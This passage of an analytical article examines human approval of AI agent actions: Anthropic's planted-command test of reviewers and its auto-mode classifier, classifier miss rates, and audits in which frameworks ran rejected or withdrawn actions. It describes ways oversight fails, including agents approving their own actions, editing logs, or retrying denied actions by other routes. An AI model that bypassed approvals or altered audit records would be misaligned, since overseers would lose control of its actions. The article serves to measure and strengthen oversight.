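These testers would have added very little to the classifier. If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 in total, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught only 6, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

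People also rejected fewer of the planted commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to plant each command, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts when theirs appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the late group may have contained more people who had clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

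### How far the result applies

Anthropic, which sells the classifier, published none of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. It also calls the participants professional testers in the article but developers in the caption of a chart that Willison describes. A tester who rarely uses a command line might read a dangerous command in full and still not recognise the danger.

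The testers probably caught the command less often because the project was artificial. They had no code of their own to lose and might not have cared what happened to a disposable environment. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, so the size of the overall error is unclear.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result reveals little about individuals. One tester in seven might catch almost every such command, or every tester might catch about one in seven. In the first case a company could look for good reviewers and learn what they do, while in the second it would do better to change the prompts. Distinguishing the two cases would require several planted commands per person.

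Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe requests, or how often the classifier would have blocked safe requests in the same sessions. A reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The test compares the classifier with the average tester, but Anthropic wrote in its earlier article on auto mode that switching to a classifier is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

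### Independent evidence

No one appears to have independently repeated the experiment. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the planted commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which rest on a separate evaluation.

Two independent studies asked people to judge a mix of proper and improper agent requests, and both found higher catch rates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens, with 20 unpaid volunteers for each. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) ran the simulated day mentioned earlier, with people from outside the software industry.

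| Test | Reviewers | Improper requests | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |

The share of improper requests probably explains much of the difference. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1 percent of images instead of 50 percent. Dangerous requests are presumably rare in everyday coding, so Anthropic's design is closer to real work in this respect. The other two designs collect more decisions from each person, which makes them better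 for comparing screens.

The catch rate also depends on which request the team plants. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually let the agent make an unrequested call to an airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A team testing these reviewers could therefore measure a catch rate of 12 percent with the first request or 79 percent with the second.

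Hossain and colleagues also measured how the information in the prompt affects reviewers' decisions. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The file contains raw invoice data that the user said not to share, but neither its name nor the recipient reveals this. With an ordinary prompt, reviewers approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests. When shown the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5 percent. A screen that connected the relevant steps lowered the figure to 24.2 percent, although this second drop could be due to chance (the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Before a company blames its reviewers for a poor score, it should check that the prompt showed them the information they needed.

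Asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made silent errors. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these errors.

### Planted images in airport and medical screening

Airports have used planted tests for years. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives or bombs to the pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88 percent of these images, and cites earlier studies with rates of roughly 80 to 90 percent. At many airports, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to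 work.

That is far above the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can catch rare dangers when the job is set up for it. Screeners are trained and certified, search for threats as their main task, and get frequent feedback. A developer who answers permission prompts is usually trying to finish some other task.

The airport hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners find, because some of the planted images look unrealistic and should be easier to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34 percent were rated unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through other items in the tray, and some lay where no attacker would hide them. The share was 65 percent for images on loose items and 8 percent for images inside bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search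 performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. Scores on planted images are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who score higher also do better on a certification test.

A planted command can be unrealistic in the same way. If the sales agent from the earlier sections asked to erase a server, the employee might reject the request only because it had nothing to do with sales. A request to send the customer list to an unfamiliar address would better test whether she reads the details.

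Planted targets can also help people find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for rare letters with planted targets mixed in. In the fourth, students found 74.4 percent of the real targets with planted ones in the mix and 68.7 percent without. Immediate feedback seemed to help further. But in the second experiment, students got no better at finding a type of target that was never planted. If that carries over to permission prompts, a company that plants only file deletions may make its staff better at noticing deletions but not other dangerous commands.

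The extra caution can lead reviewers to reject more safe requests. Chen and Howe tested planted targets as an alternative to having two people read each breast scan, using simulated images and observers who were not radiologists. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and the observers knew about them in advance. In the more realistic of the two experiments, the observers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, mostly because they had become readier to say a target was present. They were about as good as before at telling images with a target from images without one. A team that plants requests should therefore also count how many safe requests its reviewers reject.

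Doctors' responses to drug alerts in prescribing software are another comparison, but an override rate, like an approval rate, doesn't measure attention by itself. A study would also have to establish which alerts were right.

### Running a test safely

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends planting prohibited or ambiguous proposals and measuring correct rejections, decision time and workload. A company could do it like this:

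1. Write requests that exist only as text on the screen, with no command behind them. They should name files, servers and recipients that don't exist, in case somebody copies the text and runs it.
2. Tell the reviewers that tests will happen, but not when.
3. Show the requests at random points, including late in long sessions, and vary the kind of danger.
4. Reveal each test as soon as the reviewer answers, and explain what was wrong with the request. If it took the place of a real request, show the real one afterwards, so that the test answer can't authorize anything.
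5. Mark the tests in the log, where neither the reviewer nor the agent can see the mark, and leave them out of the approval rate.

Reviewers who know about the tests may assume that a real dangerous command is another test. Their instructions should therefore be to reject and report the request in either case. The security team needs a way to look up the tests, or it could spend hours investigating one.

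The number of planted requests depends on what the team wants to know. Five per reviewer would be enough to distinguish the two reviewers in the earlier illustration, who catch 90 and 10 percent of dangerous requests. If the team classed anyone with three or more catches as careful, it would misjudge each of them less than 1 percent of the time. Making the same comparison with approval rates took about 700,000 prompts per group.

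An accurate score for one person takes much longer. This table assumes one planted request per working day and a reviewer who catches half of them:

| Planted requests | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 2 weeks |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 4 weeks |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 20 weeks |

Ten planted requests are too few to discipline a reviewer fairly, but a company with 100 reviewers could get a decent average by giving each of them ten. Planting more per day would produce results sooner but make the test less realistic. If a reviewer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is genuinely dangerous, a single planted request per day is already ten times as common as the genuine ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models reviewers instead of testing them, treats each request to a person as using part of a limited supply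 of attention, which planted requests would also use.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar controlled tests of oversight, but cautions that they don't quite measure the oversight achieved in practice. Planting requests in reviewers' normal work reduces this problem, though the catch rate still applies only to the kinds of danger the team thought to plant.

### What to count when a classifier decides

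A team that uses auto mode has two error rates to measure: the share of safe actions that the classifier blocks (false alarms) and the share of dangerous actions that it allows (misses).

According to Anthropic's earlier article, the classifier's fast first check blocks 8.5 percent of safe calls and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second check reviews only the calls that the first one flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent.

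| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases from Anthropic staff | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not published |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not published |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifier changed between the tests and the dangers differed. The 17 percent miss rate is probably the most relevant to daily use, but it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 cases were ones that an employee had denied or that somebody flagged afterwards.

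An independent test on harder cases found much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the task were not. Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0 percent of the dangerous actions. Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. They attribute the gap from Anthropic's figures to a different workload and don't consider it a contradiction. They published in April, before Anthropic's later improvements, but their result is still a good reason to test a classifier on the company's own kind of work, particularly if its staff tend to give vague instructions.

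The denial rate alone won't reveal any of this. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and use Anthropic's 0.4 and 17 percent:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (10) | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Safe (9,990) | 40 | 9,950 |

The classifier denies 0.48 percent of all actions. If it caught nothing dangerous and had the same false alarms, it would still deny 0.40 percent. The denial rate, like the approval rate, is therefore a poor measure of how well dangerous actions are caught. Planted requests help here too, as does having a person check a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

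*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers identify. If both had reviewed every command in Anthropic's experiment, that share would have been 110 of 1,053 commands, or 10.4 percent. In auto mode a person doesn't normally review what the classifier allows, so 116 commands, or 11.0 percent, would have gone through.

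### When control returns to a person

If false alarms were independent of one another, they would almost never reach the limits mentioned earlier, three denials in a row or 20 in a session, at which Claude Code turns to a person. For a session of 500 calls, all of them safe:

```text
f = 0.004                     false alarms per call
500 × f = 2                   expected false alarms

chance of 3 or more in a row
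  = about 498 × f³
  = about 0.00003             1 session in 31,500

chance of 20 or more in total
  = about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴           1 session in 21 trillion
```

Real false alarms are likely to cluster. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. If the job requires a company server that nobody has added to the trusted list, the classifier may deny the first call to it and then deny the next for the same reason. After a denial, the agent looks for another way to do the job, so its next action often resembles the denied one. The classifier also judges every call against the same user messages, so if it misinterprets what the user wanted, it may repeat the mistake throughout the session.

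Even moderate clustering changes the result a lot. Suppose each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another on the next call, while the overall rate stays at 0.4 percent. The average session still has two false alarms, but they now come in a single run of two, on average, instead of separately. A quarter of the runs reach three, so about 22 percent of sessions would go back to manual approval. The 50 percent figure is invented, but the example shows why a team can't use the false-alarm rate alone to predict how often people will have to step in.

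*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, gives the one figure from practice: about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. If false alarms occurred independently on 0.4 percent of calls, about 87 percent of 500-call sessions would include at least one. Gusto's figure could be lower because denials cluster in a few sessions, or equally because its sessions are short, since 26-call sessions would also give 10 percent. A team could distinguish these explanations by recording the number of calls in each session and the position of each denial.

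Three denials in a row are more likely to share a cause than to be a coincidence. The cause may be a missing entry in the settings or an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, and a person has to find out which before approving anything.

People may not be strict when they are asked to review requests after repeated denials. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to a person, including all 7 that went beyond the task. People approved 46.1 percent of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. The prompts didn't recommend approval, and some of the actions were fairly harmless, so this doesn't measure how people treat dangerous commands. But it suggests that sending people fewer and riskier requests isn't enough to make them careful. A company that relies on people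 after repeated denials should plant some of its test requests at that stage.

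## Comparing recorded approvals with the actions that ran

A reviewer's decision is useful only if the software blocks the actions she rejects and runs the ones she approves. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports an audit that tested both. An approval log would have missed most of the faults the audit found, because such a log records the reviewer's answer but not what the software did next.

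### What the audit tested

Deng and colleagues ran paired tests from the same starting state, with a person approving an action in one run and rejecting it in the other. They checked the simulated business's records instead of relying on the agent's own account. Testing both answers matters because a useless agent can score perfectly on one of them. An agent that never acted obeyed all 100 rejections but completed none of the 100 approved actions, while one that always acted completed every approved action but ignored every rejection.

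A person's decision can fail to take effect in three places. The model has to choose the approved action. The software around the model, often called a framework or harness, has to hold the action while the person decides, then run it if they approve it. In a workflow built from connected steps, later steps have to depend on the person's answer.

| Test | Result | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
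| Three models using a shop's customer service tools | 7 of 300 approvals left unfinished; no rejected action ran | Model |
| CrewAI, a framework | 336 of 672 approved actions never ran | Software around the model |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) | One of two approved cancellations lost in all three tasks, with every model | Software around the model |
| Agno, a framework: a condition of the approval stopped holding | The transfer still ran in 4 of 4 tests with each model | Software around the model |
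| Agno: the person withdrew the approval | The old transfer still ran in 4 of 4 tests with each model | Software around the model |
| Public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool | 4 of 59 carried out the protected action after a rejection | Workflow |

Four of the seven unfinished approvals came from GPT-6.1-Sol and three from Claude Haiku 5.5, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100 of its approvals. In five of the seven, the agent asked again about something the person had already decided. One of those five followed a price difference, which may well justify asking again. The results on rejections are reassuring but not conclusive, because with 100 rejections per model, the 95 percent interval still includes failure rates of up to 3.7 percent.

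In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, 68 (2.1 percent) went unfinished. Deng and colleagues also tried restating exactly which actions the person had approved. On the same 30 tasks, this raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, though with so few tasks the improvement could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear gain.

The framework faults were more regular. CrewAI recorded the approval and kept the business data, but after certain pauses it no longer treated the approved step as pending. When Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling in a copy of the software, all 672 approved actions ran. ADK lost a cancellation only when the two approvals came back in one combined reply. Two other frameworks, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, completed every valid approval in a smaller set of control tests.

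Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked which answer the person had given. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection route correctly and then wrote the status "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an inspection that only looked for one would have passed them. (Nothing left the test environment, because the audit intercepted the outgoing requests.)

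These results are evidence that each fault exists in the version tested and that a team can find it by comparing decisions with effects. They don't estimate how often approvals fail in ordinary use, because Deng and colleagues chose situations likely to cause trouble and workflows whose approval paths they could interpret. The 672 CrewAI approvals also came from only 42 original proposals, repeated under different conditions, so it would be misleading to say that half of approvals fail.

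### Joining the two logs

Deng and colleagues compared four records: the person's decision, the call the model generated, the call the software sent on, and the change in the business data. The earliest mismatch shows where to look for the fault. If the model never generated the approved call, the fault is probably in the model or in the information it received. If the model generated the call but the software never sent it, the fault is in the framework.

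A company can start with two logs, one from the system that collects approvals and one from the service that performs the actions. It joins them on the approval identifier and then compares the other fields. In this invented pair, the employee approved an export for the sales agent:

```text
field         approval log              sales service log
approval id   apr-0204                  apr-0204
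action        export                    export
file          q3-totals.csv             customers.csv
recipient     finance@example.com       finance@example.com
approver      employee@example.com
time          expires 14:30             ran 14:12
result        approved                  success
```

The records of an approval and an export can match on identifier, action, recipient and time even when the agent exported the customer list instead of the approved quarterly totals. A join on the identifier alone would count this export as approved. The record of whether an export succeeded should come from the sales service, since an agent can report success when nothing happened. An approved action that the service tried and failed to perform also needs its own entry, because it has a different remedy from an action the agent never attempted.

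Now suppose that a company's agents made 1,000 approval requests in a month and that people accepted 970 of them. The logs also contain 50 protected actions that nobody had asked a person about. Before checking the details of each approval, the comparison gives five outcomes:

| Outcome | Count | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and run | 950 | As intended, if the approval was valid |
| Approved and not run | 20 | Reliability fault, unless there was a good reason to stop |
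| Rejected and not run | 28 | As intended |
| Rejected and run | 2 | Approval bypass |
| Run without any request | 50 | Approval bypass |

The bypasses don't affect the approval rate, which is 97 percent. Approval coverage is 1,000 out of 1,050, or about 95 percent. It reflects the 50 actions that ran without an approval request, but not the two that ran after a rejection, because those two received a decision. The comparison finds all 52 bypasses, which make up 5.2 percent of the 1,002 protected actions that ran.

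The team has to look for an approval for each action, as well as an action for each approval. Checking only the approvals would find the 20 unfinished ones but miss the 50 actions that have no approval. The team also needs a cutoff for calling an approval unfinished, such as its expiry time. Otherwise, recent approvals whose actions have not run yet will look like faults.

The term "approval bypass" describes an outcome, whether or not anybody intended it. The four n8n workflows count as bypasses even though their builders probably made mistakes. The CrewAI and ADK failures are reliability faults, because no action ran without permission. A reliability fault can still harm security, for example when a stolen token keeps working after someone approved revoking it. Researchers have also shown that approval steps can be deliberately subverted, so a team shouldn't assume that every mismatch is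 an accident.

Repeated requests also distort the count. If an agent asks twice about the same export and the employee accepts both times, the log contains two approvals for one action. One of them will look like an approved action that never ran, although no action is missing. Grouping requests by task and exact action removes most of these false alarms.

### When an approval doesn't count

Suppose six of the 950 actions in the first row ran with changed arguments, four ran after the approval had expired, and two had the agent as the approver. None of these 12 had a valid approval. Counting them as bypasses raises the total from 52 to 64, or 6.4 percent of the actions that ran.

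An approval covers only what the person saw. The employee agreed that the finance team could have the quarterly totals, so her approval doesn't extend to the customer list. *Guarded Commits*, by Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), enforces this by storing a hash of the approved item, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If the contents change after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approval is void. The fingerprint should cover the file itself and not just its name, since an agent could replace the contents of `q3-totals.csv` without renaming it. Harmless differences, such as the order of two settings, also change a fingerprint, so the software should put requests into a standard form before computing the fingerprint.

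An expired approval is not valid because the facts behind it may have changed. In the Agno tests, the person allowed a transfer only if a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then left too little money to meet that condition, but Agno made the transfer anyway. An expiry time wouldn't have prevented this if the payment went out quickly, so any condition on an approval needs to be checked again just before the action. The software also needs to check then whether the person has withdrawn the approval. When the person cancelled one transfer and approved another, Agno made the cancelled transfer before it processed her new message.

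Approval is meant to be a check on the agent, so if the agent approves its own action, nobody has checked it, however sensible the action was. Reviewers can detect self-approval in the log only if the agent has its own identity. If it works under an employee's account, the approval system should ask the employee to confirm through something the agent can't operate, such as her phone, and record how she confirmed.

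A single approval can also lead to two actions. The service might perform the export but lose its connection before replying, so the agent tries again. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach an identifier derived from the approval record to each retry, so that the service can recognise the repeat. A team that audits its logs afterwards can count the executions for each approval.

Some companies will want to reuse old approvals to reduce their reviewers' work. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on public records of past reviews. For code changes proposed by agents, they required an exact match on the change and its test results, among other things, and could reuse only 0.9 percent of decisions. For suggestions in a writing tool, they required a match on the preceding text and the type of prompt, and could reuse 72 percent, but about 38 percent of those reused decisions differed from what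 the person had decided. An earlier approval of a similar request is therefore weak evidence that a person would approve this one. If a company allows reuse, each use should create a new record that points to the original decision.

Their design makes these checks before the action runs, so a mismatch blocks the action instead of turning up in an audit. A separate component holds the credential for the protected action and uses it only when there is a matching approval. This works only if the agent has no other credential that allows the same action. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the part that checks whether every route to an action includes the right approval step, and it made no errors on 999 artificial plans, some with deliberate faults. They didn't test the whole design in a working company or against somebody trying to defeat it.

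### Keeping the log outside the agent's control

Comparing two logs is reliable only to the extent that the logs are independent. If the agent can write to both, it can record an approval nobody gave or remove an action it took. Ordinary faults can cause similar errors. For example, the n8n workflow that wrote "Approved" after a rejection would have misled anyone who used that status field as the approval record.

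The approval system should therefore write the approval log and the service should write the execution log, with the agent unable to change either. Intact logs let Cloudflare reconstruct the export job that the Drift intruder had deleted. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest an agent's action afterwards, which is hard if the agent could have edited the record.

Kodathala (2026) describes *aiAuthZ*, a system that keeps the access rules and the log on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, forming a hash chain. If somebody alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person with full control of the database could still recalculate the whole chain. Kodathala notes that such a rewrite is detectable only if somebody has kept the latest fingerprint elsewhere,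 for example with an outside auditor.

A log of exact arguments may also contain customers' names and addresses, which the company may later have to delete. Deleting an entry would break the chain, so Kodathala's system encrypts such contents and clears them on request but keeps the entry. The team would still know that an export took place, but it could check the arguments against the approval only if it had kept a fingerprint of them.

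A separate log contains only the requests that pass through the system that writes it. The company still needs the service's own record of every protected action, including those that bypassed that system. Otherwise, the 50 unrequested actions in the example could be missing from both logs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers logs and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure among the areas that can make a system high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but the sales agent probably wouldn't, because it only summarises figures and comments on them.

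Three articles matter most here. The description of Article 14 follows the text that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open about approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether the log includes the approver, the exact action and the result |
| 14, human oversight | The design must let people oversee the system effectively, override its output and stop it | How many dangerous requests an overseer has to catch |
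| 26, duties of deployers | The organisation using the system must assign competent, trained people with authority, monitor the system and keep its logs | How to show that those people paid attention |

Article 12 describes most of the required events by their purpose, which is to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets a minimum list of log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That log must identify the people who verified a match, which is the closest the article comes to requiring an approver field. With some exceptions, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm such a match separately before anybody acts on it. For other high-risk systems, neither article requires a person to approve each action.

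Article 14 also requires designs that help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing blind approval, but it sets no test for it. A company could show its reviewers a warning about automation bias without measuring whether they reject a planted request.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them and unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers logs that the high-risk system itself generates, so it may not clearly cover an approval log on a separate system or an authorization server's log of tokens. A company that wants to compare approvals with actions should keep all of these logs for the same period, because otherwise some may be deleted before they can be compared.

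*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring agent that a private company introduces in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet the requirements.

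None of the three articles mentions approval rates, approval coverage, decision times or a comparison of approvals with executed actions. If a company reported that people approved 97 percent of requests, the Act would give no standard for judging that figure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. It proposes also recording when a person exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. That is one interpretation of Article 12, and a company that logs only system events might reasonably argue for another.

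IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence showing who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These records would establish that somebody had the authority to stop an agent, but the company would still have to check the execution log to confirm that the agent stopped.

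The European Commission is to issue guidelines on applying all three articles. These could specify, for example, whether an approval record has to identify the exact action, and whether an organisation must check that its systems do not run rejected actions.
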